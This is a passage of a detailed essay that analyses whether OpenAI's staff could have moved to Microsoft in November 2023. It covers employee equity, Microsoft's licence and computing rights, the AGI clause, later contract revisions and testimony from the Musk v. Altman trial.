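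Nadella said a mass departure would have been very bad for both companies. Sutskever said he supported the reinstatement because he feared the turmoil would destroy OpenAI, and called it a "Hail Mary". Nadella said he made his offer to keep the staff from forming a separate company or being recruited away one by one. He described his aim as helping the board "get control of their own employees". If he was right about the danger of a mass departure, the offer kept the team together until the two sides could settle, and OpenAI survived to pursue its mission.

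The last premise concerns what the nonprofit gained. Bret Taylor, who chairs its board, told the jury that the mission remained "front-and-center" and that outside investment made the organisation more likely to achieve it. By the time of the trial the nonprofit held 26% of the for-profit company, a stake that OpenAI representatives valued at nearly $200 billion. Nadella called the nonprofit "one of the largest nonprofits in the world". Taylor and the lawyers were defending the whole partnership and the 2025 restructuring, not the job offer specifically. The offer is relevant because the nonprofit would have been left with very little if the company had collapsed in November 2023.

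Musk's side attacked the idea that the money served the mission. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified about the 2023 terms, which set a target payout for each investor and for the nonprofit, totaling $275 billion. Microsoft's share was $92 billion and the nonprofit's was $6.08 billion, or about 2.2%. Schizer asked whether Microsoft's contribution had been worth 15 times as much. His percentage covers only the first $275 billion, because any profits beyond the targets would have gone to the nonprofit. But the investors' targets rose 20% a year from 2025, which pushed back the point at which the nonprofit would receive them. GeekWire reported that Nadella also conceded in cross-examination that he knew of no full-time employees at the nonprofit before March 2026, nor of any grants or research it had produced.

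The defendants face a harder question about what put OpenAI in danger. Nadella says the board's clumsy dismissal of Altman caused the crisis and Microsoft's offer contained it. Toner says the offer made a mass departure more believable. Both can be true, because an employee with a guaranteed job has less reason to rush to a competitor and also less reason to back down. The same promise could have steadied the staff and left the directors with few options.

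### Where the accounts part

In *The OpenAI outcome is pretty ideal for Microsoft*, a Fortune newsletter published the day after the settlement, Meyer (2023) treated the absorption as a real option for Microsoft but thought Altman's return suited the company better. He expected Microsoft to have more influence over OpenAI and fewer surprises, without the trouble of what would arguably have been "a merger of sorts". He also wrote that it looked as if "the money won".

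If Microsoft could have absorbed OpenAI's staff, its offer would have put more pressure on the board, and that pressure could have saved the company by defeating the board. The last two accounts, which treat the offer as an override and as a rescue, disagree less about what happened than about whose interests the board's defeat served. The directors had said that destroying the company could be consistent with the mission. Anyone who agrees will find it hard to say that Microsoft's intervention rescued that mission, however many jobs it saved.

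The accounts do conflict on five matters of fact and law:

1. **Would the staff have gone?** There was no near-acquisition if most of them would have stayed at OpenAI. The lever needed only the directors to believe in the threat. For the rescue, it is enough that the staff would have left for somewhere, whether or not Microsoft was their destination.
2. **What could they have worked with?** Patel and Nishball's estimates ran from hardly any interruption to half a year's delay. A new team with no right to OpenAI's code and training data, or without enough computers, would have been a much weaker substitute for the company.
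3. **Could anyone have stopped it?** Thompson saw "zero risk of an antitrust lawsuit". Two days later Meyer thought that hiring the staff would have set off alarm bells with regulators. OpenAI's remaining board might also have gone to court over its technology.
4. **What did the offer do to the board?** Toner says it changed the directors' reasoning. Sutskever testified that he avoided the internet that weekend and did not at first know about Microsoft's plan, so the offer may have weighed differently with different directors.
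5. **What safeguards were at stake?** Asked why he had suggested no one with a background in safety, Nadella said he "didn't think the challenge was safety". Musk's lawyers think it was. The answer depends on how much OpenAI's safety governance (the duties, bodies, staff, budgets and powers by which a developer can delay, change or stop a model) restrained the company in 2023, and how much of it would have survived inside Microsoft.

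## Whether the staff would have gone to Microsoft

By the end of Monday, 747 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed the letter, but only Brockman and a few researchers had resigned. For Microsoft to absorb the staff, employees had to leave OpenAI, choose Microsoft over a rival or a start-up of their own, and move together and soon, so that Microsoft received a working team. There is fairly good evidence that many would have left, weaker evidence that they would have chosen Microsoft, and little evidence that the whole company would have arrived there within weeks.

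### Profit participation units and the share sale

OpenAI paid its staff partly in profit participation units. Each unit gave its holder a claim on the for-profit arm's future profits, up to a ceiling. The units did not trade on any stock exchange, so employees depended on tender offers to turn them into cash.

One such sale was nearly complete when the board fired Altman. Investors led by Thrive Capital were to buy units at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. They would buy existing units, so the money would go to the sellers and not to OpenAI, according to the human-resources news site HRKatha. The site put OpenAI's valuation in April 2023 at about $28 billion, so on paper an employee's units had roughly tripled in value in seven months.

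The firing put the sale in doubt. Within hours, Thrive put its investment on hold and suggested that it would go ahead, and employees would get their payouts, only if Altman returned, according to an account excerpted on Readwise. The Information's *OpenAI's $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing* reported that by Saturday, three former employees who had planned to sell expected either no sale or a lower price. By Saturday night the sale looked safe again because staff were working to bring Altman back, but then the board appointed Shear. On Monday, *The OpenAI saga is far from over* (Shontell, 2023) said that the buyers had not yet wired the money and that the deal was "as good as dead" without Altman.

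Keach Hagey, the author of a biography of Altman called *The Optimist*, thinks this weighed heavily with the staff. "The employees were looking at millions of dollars each", she said in an interview summarised in TWiT's *The Optimist's Gambit*. She said they expected their equity to be worthless if Altman left, because he was the one who had built the relationships with investors. (TWiT generated the summary with AI and had people edit it, so Hagey's exact words are a little uncertain.)

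The investors meant to buy up to $1 billion of stock, and conceivably more, from employees and other holders, according to The Information's *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns*. At the $86 billion valuation, $1 billion was only a little over 1% of the company. Even if current employees had received all of it, they would have averaged about $1.3 million each.

Most of what employees stood to lose was therefore the value of units they had not yet sold. If OpenAI collapsed, they would lose the chance to sell in December, and their units would be worth very little, both the vested ones they had already earned and the unvested ones they would earn by staying.

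Staff lost nothing on the price in the end. OpenAI gave them an extra month, until 5 January 2024, to join the share sale. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Deal Lets Employees Sell Shares at $86 Billion Valuation* (2024) reported that the deal had closed by mid-February at the same $86 billion valuation.

### What Microsoft expected to pay

Journalists covering Nadella's evidence reported two different costs for bringing the staff to Microsoft, and some described the money differently. Gulf News' *Microsoft boss 'proud' of profit-making OpenAI investment* attributed the estimate to one of OpenAI's co-founders, while the others attributed it to Nadella.

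| Account | Sum | What the money was for |
|---|---|---|
| GeekWire, on Nadella's deposition | roughly $25 billion | Matching employees' compensation and unvested equity |
| The American Bazaar, on the trial | nearly $25 billion | Hiring Altman, his leadership team and many employees, and matching their salaries, stock packages and equity expectations |
| Gulf News, on the trial | approximately $25 billion | Acquiring the equity stakes of employees who followed Altman and Brockman |
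| Atkins, on the trial | up to $29 billion | Bringing Altman and others to Microsoft |

The $25 billion figure is better supported because three accounts give it, one of them drawing on Nadella's sworn deposition. The $29 billion was probably a ceiling, although none of the four accounts presents the two numbers together. The $29 billion in the headline of Bloomberg's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026) comes from the same trial but refers to Brockman's own stake at 2026 prices, not to Microsoft's offer.

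The descriptions in the table differ on which equity Microsoft would have covered, which would have mattered a great deal to employees. GeekWire mentions only unvested equity. On that reading, Microsoft would have replaced what people gave up by leaving OpenAI early, but not the units they had already earned. The longest-serving employees would probably have held the most vested units and therefore done worst. Gulf News describes Microsoft acquiring employees' stakes, which would presumably have included vested units. The staff letter doesn't resolve the difference, because it mentions positions for everyone but not pay.

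$25 billion divided among 770 people is about $32 million each. Few employees can have expected anywhere near that much. Patel and Nishball thought Microsoft would offer packages of $10 million or more to people who had been at OpenAI for several years. Recent hires would presumably have received much less.

A few very large holdings explain part of the gap. In May 2026, when OpenAI was valued at $852 billion, Brockman's stake was worth nearly $30 billion and Sutskever's about $7 billion. If they owned the same fractions of the company in 2023, their stakes were then worth about $3 billion and $0.7 billion. This is a rough assumption, because OpenAI has since restructured and raised money. Without the two men, the average for the other 768 employees is still nearly $28 million. Either other senior people also held very large stakes, or Microsoft's estimate included much besides the market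 value of the units. The second explanation is plausible because GeekWire's description covers compensation as well as equity.

Microsoft shares are easy to sell and much less risky than units in a start-up, but the ones Patel and Nishball expected as a replacement would have vested over several years. An employee who had been about to sell units for cash in December would have had to work at Microsoft for years to collect the full amount.

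On money alone, most employees would have done best if Altman returned, because the sale would go ahead and they would keep any units they did not sell. Going to Microsoft on matched pay was a decent second choice, and staying at OpenAI without him was probably the worst of the three. Employees who ranked the options this way had good reason to threaten to go to Microsoft, even though they would have preferred not to go.

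### Would they have left OpenAI?

The resignations on Friday are the best evidence that the threat was serious. Brockman and three senior researchers left before Microsoft had announced any job for them. Patel and Nishball counted two of the researchers, Jakub Pachocki and Szymon Sidor, among the key leaders of the work on GPT-4, which was then OpenAI's most advanced model, and on its planned successor. The four were about half of one percent of the staff, but a laboratory can become unable to build its next model long before most of its employees leave.

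Nearly everyone else stayed at work while threatening to leave. That doesn't show they were bluffing, because the negotiations over Altman's return lasted all weekend and resumed on Monday. Anyone who resigned on Saturday would have given up unvested equity over a dispute that might be settled by Sunday. The five days were too short to show what employees would have done after a final refusal to bring Altman back.

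The clearest statement from inside the company came from Mira Murati, who told a Bloomberg conference in San Francisco on 4 June 2026 that she had realised the board's decision could be catastrophic for OpenAI. She said the company would very probably have fallen apart if she had not acted quickly. 凤凰网's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), a Chinese report based on Bloomberg's, adds that she had said much the same when she testified in *Musk v. Altman*. The Next Web's *Mira Murati resurfaces after 18 months with a warning about AI governance* quotes her saying that OpenAI would have "imploded" without her involvement.

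Murati was well placed to judge, because she ran the company for two days that weekend and signed the letter. She also admitted in her testimony that she had concerns about how Altman led, so she was not an uncritical supporter. But her claim is partly about her own importance. According to the Chinese report's headline, OpenAI would have broken up if Altman had not returned, but in the words the report quotes, she describes what would have happened if *she* had done nothing. Toner gave a less flattering account in a deposition, saying that Murati was waiting to see how things would turn out and did not realise that she was the one deciding the outcome. Both women thought that what senior staff did would determine what everyone else did.

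Murati's prediction was about whether OpenAI would survive. The company could have collapsed with its staff going to many different employers, so her statement is good evidence that staff would have left but almost no evidence of how many would have gone to Microsoft.

### What a signature was worth

If 97% of a company's staff sign a letter saying they may resign, it doesn't follow that nearly 97% would resign, because an employee could have good reasons to sign without intending to move to Microsoft.

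An employee could have reason to sign the letter whether or not they were willing to work for Microsoft. Suppose the employee holds units worth $5 million if Altman returns and nothing if he doesn't, and that one more name on the letter raises the chance of his return by a tenth of a percentage point. Signing is then worth $5,000 to that employee, and more to someone who also likes Altman or wants the crisis to end. The employee doesn't have to carry out the threat to leave if it works, and is still free to stay if it fails, because the letter says only that signers "may" leave.

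Signing a demand that the board resign becomes less risky as more people sign. The board could dismiss the first ten signers, but it could not dismiss 500 and keep the company running. Eventually the risk shifts to those who have not signed. By Monday evening only 23 names were missing, and if Altman returned, his supporters could easily work out whose they were. The last few hundred signatures are therefore much weaker evidence than the first few hundred of what anyone would have done.

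Employees were also under pressure to sign. Some who hesitated received "imploring calls and messages" from colleagues, according to the account on Readwise. Senior executives had signed, so employees could see where their own managers stood. Thrive had made it known that the payouts depended on Altman. None of this amounts to coercion, and the colleagues who called may have been sincerely afraid of losing the place where they worked. But it means some of the 747 signed because of their colleagues or the money, rather than because they had decided to leave.

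Shontell understood that one of the venture capital firms had helped to draft the letter. She did not name the firm or give a source, so the evidence is weak. If she is right, though, the firm helped to write a threat that it can't have wanted the staff to carry out. Shontell pointed out that the venture investors could not put money into a team inside Microsoft, and that their existing investment in OpenAI might go to zero without Altman and Brockman. The firm would have wanted the letter to frighten the board into reinstating Altman.

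All this suggests that the letter overstated how many employees had made up their minds, but it may also have made a mass departure more likely. Employees could only guess what their colleagues would do until Monday, when they learned that almost all of them had publicly threatened to leave. If the board had refused, employees who had signed only to help Altman would have had to consider staying at OpenAI without its best researchers and with units that nobody wanted to buy. Some would have left because they expected others to leave.

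### Microsoft or somewhere else?

Employees who left OpenAI could have joined any competitor, because California does not enforce non-compete clauses. InformationWeek's *Weekend OpenAI Drama Ends with Huge Microsoft Power Play* reported that Patrick Moorhead, the chief executive of the analyst firm Moor Insights & Strategy, thought Amazon, Google and Facebook would probably try to hire them too.

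Marc Benioff made the most specific rival offer, promising that Salesforce would match researchers' pay. Jones reported in *Sharks are circling OpenAI on the hunt for AI talent* (2023) that the recruits would join the company's Einstein research team under its chief scientist, Silvio Savarese. People at Meta and Nvidia also advertised openings, but without such promises.

These offers were useful to individuals but could not have replaced OpenAI for the group. Benioff promised to match researchers' pay, which did not help most people in sales, policy or operations. Before that Monday, his research team had been advertising four jobs and two internships. A researcher who went there would have worked on someone else's projects, with only those colleagues who also chose to go there.

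A new start-up would have kept the group together. Vinod Khosla had said on Sunday night that he was prepared to fund one led by Altman and Brockman. But Patel and Nishball thought it would have found it very hard to get enough computing power to build a successor to GPT-4 before Google or Anthropic did. It would also have had no revenue for replacing the staff's lost units.

Microsoft could offer matched pay, Altman and Brockman as managers, and the chance to work with former colleagues. For a researcher who wanted to continue the same work, it was clearly the strongest alternative to OpenAI. But even Nadella didn't assume the staff would come. He feared that they would form a rival start-up or be recruited piecemeal, and he would have had less need to hurry if they had been certain to follow Altman to Microsoft.

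Some employees may also have disliked the idea of working for a corporation as large as Microsoft. Patel and Nishball's answer was high pay, and perhaps equity in the new group itself. That might have satisfied people who had joined a start-up to get rich, but not people who had joined OpenAI because a nonprofit controlled it. It is hard to say how many employees had joined for that reason, because on the Monday of the letter they had the same reason as everyone else to want OpenAI restored.

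Altman later testified that he returned to OpenAI rather than join Microsoft because he cared about the mission and thought this was the last chance to create a laboratory with OpenAI's structure (Luciano-Adams, *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk*, 2026). He had an obvious interest in saying so, because Musk was accusing him of abandoning that mission. But he also described the Microsoft job as the easier and more lucrative course, which suggests that he regarded it as a real possibility. He was comparing it with a return to OpenAI, though, so his testimony doesn't show what he would have done if the board had refused to take him back.

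Where the staff went would have depended on where Altman went. Their letter referred to a subsidiary "run by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman", and many signatories were promising to follow those two men more than to join Microsoft. If Altman had accepted Khosla's money instead of joining Microsoft, much of the staff would probably have gone with him.

Employees who need a work visa to stay in the United States can't easily resign before finding another job, because they soon need a new employer to sponsor them. Benioff addressed this in a separate post that extended his offer to any OpenAI employee whose visa status the upheaval might affect. A general assurance of a job at an unregistered Microsoft subsidiary was not enough for these employees to resign on. But once Microsoft had made a formal offer, it would have looked safer to them than a new start-up, because it was a large company used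 to sponsoring foreign workers.

### Together and quickly

Microsoft needed the staff to arrive as a team. If 300 people had joined over six months while others went to Google, Anthropic and Salesforce, Microsoft would have gained many good employees but not a second OpenAI.

Even the optimistic accounts disagree about how many staff would have come. Patel and Nishball expected "hundreds of technical staff", far fewer than 770 people. The American Bazaar describes the estimate as covering the leadership and "many" employees. The offer was open to everyone. The letter described it that way, and Luciano-Adams reports that Toner and Nadella both did so in court. On Monday, though, Jones noted that Microsoft had not commented on hiring the entire company. Nadella said that day that OpenAI's employees were being brought on board, but The Decoder (2023) observed that he did not explain what this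 meant.

Microsoft would have needed time to settle pay. To match an employee's compensation, it had to know what units that person held, how many had vested and what they were worth. The $86 billion valuation came from a sale that the firing had put in doubt, so Microsoft would have had to decide whether to pay the pre-crisis value or less. Brockman's stake was at least hundreds of times larger than a new recruit's. Microsoft could have promised everyone the old value and worked out the details later, but an employee with $10 million at stake would probably have wanted to see a contract before resigning.

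Those who had already resigned and the researchers closest to them were the most likely to move quickly. They had the least to lose at OpenAI, and Microsoft had the strongest reason to settle their terms first. Others might have waited for a written offer, compared it with what Google would pay, or stayed to keep ChatGPT running. Waiting would have been harder if OpenAI was visibly collapsing, and as many people might have moved out of fear in a week as Microsoft could normally recruit in a year. Still, it seems more likely that a core of researchers would have joined Microsoft within days and some of the others would have followed more slowly than that 747 people would have walked out together.

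### The same sum at 2026 prices

Microsoft's estimate of $25 billion was about 29% of OpenAI's $86 billion valuation. The same percentage can be applied to investors' $852 billion valuation of OpenAI in spring 2026. The table assumes a staff of about 4,500.

| | November 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Valuation | $86 billion | $852 billion |
| Employees | 770 | about 4,500 |
| Cost of matching 29% of the value | $25 billion | about $248 billion |
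| Average per employee | about $32 million | about $55 million |

A starting point of $29 billion instead gives a 2026 cost of about $287 billion, or $64 million per employee. With the lower estimate, each additional $100 billion in OpenAI's valuation adds about $29 billion to the cost.

These illustrative figures are probably too high. The nonprofit now holds 26% of the company and Microsoft holds 27%, which leaves 47% for employees and all other investors. A 29% staff stake would be more than three-fifths of that remainder. The $25 billion may also have included pay that does not rise with the valuation.

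Microsoft's position has also changed. Its 27% stake in OpenAI was worth about $230 billion at the spring valuation. If OpenAI's staff threatened to leave today, hiring them would cost Microsoft perhaps $248 billion, and their departure would destroy much of the stake's value.

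## What technology and computing power Microsoft could have used

OpenAI's staff could have continued their work at Microsoft only if it had the necessary technology and machines, and in November 2023 Nadella claimed that it did. He told the journalist Kara Swisher that Microsoft's role was "not hands off" and that the company was "below them, above them and around them", according to Courthouse News. The American Bazaar quotes more of the remark: "We have all the IP [intellectual property] rights and all the capability."

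Musk's lawyer Steven Molo asked Nadella about this at the trial in May 2026, because it sounded like a boast about control. Nadella answered that he had meant the technology. Customers had bought Copilot and other products built on OpenAI's models, and he wanted them to know that "they can count on us". He said Microsoft would still have had its position in the technology if OpenAI had imploded. He also testified that the agreement gave Microsoft rights to OpenAI's intellectual property but not control of the company, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in Redmondmag's *Nadella Testimony Sharpens Focus on Microsoft Role* (2026).

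His explanation is believable, but it makes the claim much narrower. Microsoft had what it needed to keep Copilot running, which was the finished models and enough machines to run them, but a team building the successor to GPT-4 would have needed more.

### Owning a technology and holding a licence to it

OpenAI owned its models, and Microsoft held a licence to use and sell them. A licence holder can do only what its contract allows, whereas an owner can use the technology for any purpose, change it, sell it and refuse it to others. Microsoft's licence was "exclusive", which normally shuts out even the owner, but OpenAI had kept the right to sell its own technology. In practice, the exclusivity meant that no third company, such as Google or Amazon, could get the same rights.

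Microsoft's licence never covered everything OpenAI might make. In July 2019, OpenAI announced that it planned to license "some of our pre-AGI technologies" (quoted by the software developer Simon Willison in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, 2026).

Microsoft had copies of OpenAI's models, not just access to a service that OpenAI could switch off. In October 2020, Altman texted Musk that OpenAI had given Microsoft a copy of GPT-3, an earlier model, for use in Microsoft's own products. By November 2023, according to Patel and Nishball, Microsoft also had full legal rights and access to the weights of GPT-4, versions of it trained further for particular uses, and the image generator DALL-E 3.

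But having a copy of GPT-4 didn't necessarily give Microsoft the right to build on it. Altman's new team would have wanted to use it to develop GPT-5, and a licence to run GPT-4 inside Word doesn't necessarily permit that. On the Friday Altman was fired, Nadella wrote that Microsoft had "full access to everything we need to deliver on our innovation agenda". Patel and Nishball took this as a thinly veiled threat, and agreed that Microsoft did not need OpenAI to sell Copilot. But "innovation agenda" is too vague to show whether Microsoft could also use GPT-4 to develop a successor.

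Microsoft RAI Inc. would have been a new legal entity, so it could have used the models only if Microsoft's licence extended to its subsidiaries. Large companies usually insist on such terms, so this was probably a small obstacle.

### What a new team could have used on the Monday

The table describes the position on 20 November 2023, the Monday after the firing. It assumes that OpenAI's remaining board did not cooperate and that no court had yet stepped in.

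| Asset | Owner | Microsoft's right | Usable that Monday? | What would have been missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | OpenAI | Licence and access to the files | Yes, at least for products | Clear rights to unfinished models |
| Source code | OpenAI | Licence to at least the code that runs the models | In part | Perhaps the code for training them |
| Training data | OpenAI, as a collection | Unclear, though the files were on Azure | Doubtful | A large collection to gather and clean again |
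| Unpublished research | OpenAI | Some "know-how", to an unclear extent | Mostly through the people who arrived | Records of experiments, including failures |
| Computing clusters | Microsoft | Ownership, subject to its promises to OpenAI | Some of them | Machines that OpenAI could insist on keeping |
| ChatGPT and its users | OpenAI | None over the service, but Microsoft could sell its own chatbot | No | Accounts, saved conversations, subscribers |
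| Brand | OpenAI | No reported right to run a laboratory under the name | No | The name the public knew |
| Business contracts | OpenAI and its customers | Microsoft had its own contracts with Azure customers | Only its own | Every customer who dealt with OpenAI directly |

For research, the important doubts were those Patel and Nishball raised about the data and code for two stages of training a language model. In pre-training, the model learns to predict text from an enormous collection that the laboratory has gathered and filtered. In reinforcement learning, the laboratory rewards the model for good answers. Patel and Nishball were sure that OpenAI stored all the data and code for both stages on Azure, so Microsoft physically held the files. But storing customers' files does not give a cloud provider the right to use them, and copying them without permission would have invited a claim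 under trade-secret law.

ChatGPT would have been the most visible loss. It had reached 100 million users within two months of its launch. In early 2023, according to texts that GeekWire found in the court files, Altman told Nadella that ChatGPT had 6 million daily users, the most OpenAI's machines could handle, and that OpenAI had turned away 50 million people who tried to sign up. Microsoft already offered a chatbot built on the same models in Bing, but it could not transfer anyone's ChatGPT account or $20 monthly subscription.

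Microsoft could have afforded to lose OpenAI's revenue, which was $2 billion in 2023, far less than the $25 billion Microsoft expected to spend on the staff. The loss of users might have mattered more to the researchers, because they learn where a model fails from real conversations.

OpenAI's board would have kept control of ChatGPT, but with hardly any staff to run it and on computers that belonged to Microsoft. Business customers who wanted OpenAI's models from a supplier with engineers could have bought them through Azure, so Microsoft might have gained many of OpenAI's contracts over time, even though it had no right to them.

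### The machines

Nadella's phrase "all the capability" comes closest to being literally true for computing. Patel and Nishball expected one of OpenAI's next training supercomputers, in Arizona, to have more than 75,000 GPUs on a single site by the middle of 2024. They estimated Microsoft's direct purchases for that year at more than 400,000 GPUs, to train models and run them for customers. Microsoft also had tens of thousands more coming through deals with the cloud companies CoreWeave, Lambda and Oracle. A cluster the size of the Arizona cluster would have taken less than a fifth of the direct purchases.

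Microsoft had promised many of its machines to OpenAI, however. Patel and Nishball believed that Microsoft was on course to deliver far more than the contract required. If so, it could have given the surplus to the new team without breaking any promise. They also thought Microsoft's lawyers might take back machines that OpenAI already had or was about to get. This second idea is much more speculative, and they admitted to "big question marks" over what the contract guaranteed. They expected Microsoft to need still more GPUs to supply both the new team and OpenAI.

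Nadella testified, according to GeekWire, that Microsoft could not build two supercomputers, which points to the same constraint. After a mass departure, an OpenAI with few researchers could have insisted on its contract and kept the machines best suited to training. It might not have wanted to, because it had to pay for the supercomputers and would have had little use for a training cluster without people to train models, although ChatGPT still needed a great deal of capacity. A new team at Microsoft could probably have had some machines within days, and a cluster large enough for a GPT-4 successor some months later.

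The staff would have had to give up OpenAI's project to design its own chips, which Patel and Nishball considered effectively dead without Altman. They thought the same goal would be easier to achieve at Microsoft because it had its own chip programme.

### The AGI clause

OpenAI's board did have one power that could have cut Microsoft off from technology. In outline, the AGI clause worked as follows:

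1. **OpenAI builds a system that might be AGI.** The companies' 2019 contract became public during the trial. *The Verge*'s item *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* gives its definition, which is almost word for word the one in OpenAI's charter.
2. **The nonprofit board decides whether it is AGI.** Microsoft had no vote on this.
3. **If the board decides that it is, Microsoft gets no rights to it.** Fortune (2024) quotes OpenAI's statement that such a system would be "excluded from IP licenses and other commercial terms with Microsoft".
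4. **Microsoft keeps its licence to earlier models.** Willison describes the clause more broadly, as cancelling Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology altogether. OpenAI's own wording is better evidence, and it excludes only the AGI system. GeekWire likewise describes the effect as a loss of future models.

The 2023 agreement apparently made it harder to declare that OpenAI had achieved AGI. In December 2024 The Information reported, based on documents OpenAI had given to investors, that AGI would count as achieved only when OpenAI had systems that could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* presents this as an addition to the older definition, so a system would have to meet both, while Willison reads it as a replacement.

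Accounts conflict on whether Microsoft's 2023 rights already included AGI. Luciano-Adams reports that Molo told the court they did. The Decoder cites a source who told The Information that Microsoft would get any technology OpenAI developed by 2030, whether or not it was AGI. But Piedmont Exedra reports that Microsoft had no rights to post-AGI technology under the initial agreements and gained them only in the 2025 restructuring. GeekWire also treats this exclusion as part of the terms in force until then.

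The documents support the later date. When Microsoft (2025) and OpenAI announced their new terms that October, they listed rights to post-AGI models among the changes. Musk's complaint also supports it. In the passage reproduced in *Musk Challenges Legality of OpenAI’s Microsoft Deal*, he asked the court to declare that GPT-4 and several later models were AGI and thus outside Microsoft's licence. The defendants denied the claim. His request would have made no sense if the 2023 licence had covered AGI.

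Molo may have meant something narrower. With the $100 billion test in place, Microsoft would have kept its rights to a system that met the 2019 definition but could not yet earn that much. Someone could fairly call that access to AGI. This reading is a guess, because the companies had not disclosed the 2023 agreement when The Information described it. But the 2025 announcement and the complaint are enough to conclude that in November 2023 the licence did not cover a system the board had validly declared to be AGI.

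A board without staff could formally have invoked the clause, since the decision belonged to the directors, but it is hard to see what they could have declared. GPT-4 did not outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and OpenAI was losing money. A year later, the company still did not expect an annual profit before 2029, so it would have been difficult to argue that it met the $100 billion test.

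Even a valid declaration would have achieved little. The clause applied to systems that OpenAI built, and OpenAI was not going to build AGI without researchers. If Altman's team had built it at Microsoft without OpenAI's technology, OpenAI's directors would have had no say over whether it counted as AGI. Willison quotes a 2023 hypothetical by the columnist Matt Levine in which the board pays the investors their capped return, says "bye" and goes back to running OpenAI for humanity, but the board could only do that if OpenAI still had staff.

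### Engineers inside OpenAI

A team with GPT-4's weights can run the model, test it and train it further. It can't work out from the weights how OpenAI chose its data, which training runs failed, or how its engineers kept thousands of GPUs working together for months. Researchers write some of this down and remember much of the rest. A newcomer with all the files would still repeat many of the researchers' mistakes, and each one can waste weeks on a very expensive machine.

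Microsoft had negotiated the right to place its own people at OpenAI to gain some of this know-how. Luciano-Adams describes a right to embed 20 engineers in the first three years of the 2023 agreement. Piedmont Exedra reports a right to place 20 full-time employees, and later one for every ten OpenAI employees. The accounts differ on whether the later ratio applied to all employees or only to engineers.

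If the three years began in January 2023, the limit in November was still 20 people, equal to about 2.6% of OpenAI's staff. A limit of one person for every ten of OpenAI's 770 employees would have been 77. Neither account gives how many people Microsoft had sent.

Twenty engineers could have learned a lot about running OpenAI's models and helped guide OpenAI's staff when they arrived at Microsoft, but they could not have replaced them. Microsoft already had the weights, the machines and the right to embed its people when it estimated that OpenAI's staff would cost another $25 billion. It probably would not have considered paying that much if it had thought the weights were enough.

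The staff's arrival would also have made the gaps in the files less serious. Someone who has written a training program once can write a second one much faster, and knows which parts weren't worth writing. (How much they could lawfully reuse is another matter.)

### How long the work would have stopped

Copilot would have kept running without interruption. Patel and Nishball estimated that the next model would have been delayed by anywhere from almost no time to six months, depending on access to the old training data and code. They estimated a delay of more than a year for an independent start-up, because it would have had to rebuild GPT-4 and find its own GPUs.

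These figures imply that Microsoft's machines and its copy of GPT-4 would have saved the team at least six months. The estimate is rough, because a start-up could have collected data while it waited for GPUs. Still, the time saved may help explain why Nadella could expect Altman to prefer joining Microsoft to raising money from investors.

Patel and Nishball published their estimates that Monday without showing how they reached them. They also assumed that the core team was already on its way. The forecast for a start-up looks the most solid, since Microsoft and other large buyers had already ordered huge numbers of GPUs. The forecast of almost no interruption looks the weakest, because it depended on rights that Patel and Nishball were unsure of and allowed no time for settling contracts, moving machines or answering a lawsuit. Six months or somewhat more seems a better guess than four,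 and it could have taken much longer if several of the leading researchers had gone elsewhere.

### The same rights in 2026

Microsoft and OpenAI have since rewritten most of these terms, first in October 2025 and again in April 2026.

| | November 2023 | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models and products | Exclusive licence, apart from OpenAI's own rights | Exclusive rights, with access through 2032 | Non-exclusive licence through 2032 |
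| AGI | Outside the licence if OpenAI's board declared it | Post-AGI models included; independent panel checks any declaration | Payments to Microsoft no longer depend on it |
| Research methods | Some know-how, to an unclear extent | Rights until 2030, or until the panel verifies AGI if sooner | No change reported |
| Cloud | Azure only | Microsoft gives up first refusal on new work | Any cloud, with products available first on Azure |

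The October 2025 terms accompanied the restructuring that turned OpenAI's business into a public benefit corporation. Bret Taylor testified that the nonprofit's board still controls the company. Under the new terms, however, the board can no longer cut Microsoft off from a future model by declaring AGI. Independent experts must verify any such declaration, and Microsoft keeps its rights to models and products through 2032 either way. The companies attached "safety guardrails" to the post-AGI models but did not specify them.

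Microsoft and OpenAI defined research IP as the confidential methods used in developing models and systems, and gave Microsoft rights to it for less time than to the finished products. These methods are roughly the know-how that a new team would have found hardest to replace in 2023.

In February 2026, when OpenAI announced new funding and partners, Microsoft published a joint statement with OpenAI saying that Microsoft's exclusive licence was unchanged. On 27 April, the companies made the licence non-exclusive. Nusca (2026) reports in *Gird your loins, Musk v. Altman got its jury* that OpenAI may now sell its products on any cloud, while Microsoft receives 20% of OpenAI's revenue until 2030, up to an undisclosed total.

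The AGI clause no longer affects those payments, which continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison concludes from this that the clause is dead, but a finding of AGI might still end Microsoft's rights to research methods early, because the April terms he quotes cover models and products but not those methods.

The loss of exclusivity would make little difference if OpenAI's staff threatened to move to Microsoft today, because Microsoft could still use the same models even if Amazon or Google also had a licence to them. Microsoft's claim to the finished models is also more secure than in 2023, since OpenAI's directors can no longer end it on their own.

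Microsoft's position as a supplier of computing power is weaker than it was in November 2023, when OpenAI's board had nowhere else to run its models. OpenAI has committed to buying $250 billion of Azure services, but six days after the 2025 restructuring closed, it also signed a seven-year, $38 billion deal with Amazon Web Services. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, wrote in January 2026 that the company had relied on a single provider three years earlier and now had several. If a board lost its staff to Microsoft in the same dispute today, it could still use another company's computers to run ChatGPT and train new models, provided it could find people to do the work.

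## Legal obstacles, and later deals that tested them

No court could have ordered OpenAI's employees to stay. The board could have sued over any code or data employees took to Microsoft, and regulators could have investigated the move as a merger. But most of these cases would have taken months, and Microsoft would have had a team at work by then.

The table gives rough estimates for November 2023, assuming that OpenAI's board refused to cooperate.

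| Obstacle | Who could have acted | Earliest likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Non-compete clauses | Nobody, because California voids them | None |
| Trade secrets | OpenAI | Days for a temporary order about files, months for anything broader |
| Interference with contracts | OpenAI | Months or years, probably ending in damages |
| Duties of departing officers | OpenAI | Months or years, probably ending in damages |
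| Charitable assets | The attorneys general of California and Delaware, perhaps a donor | Days if someone was transferring assets, otherwise months |
| Merger control | US and British competition authorities | Weeks for an interim order, months for a decision |

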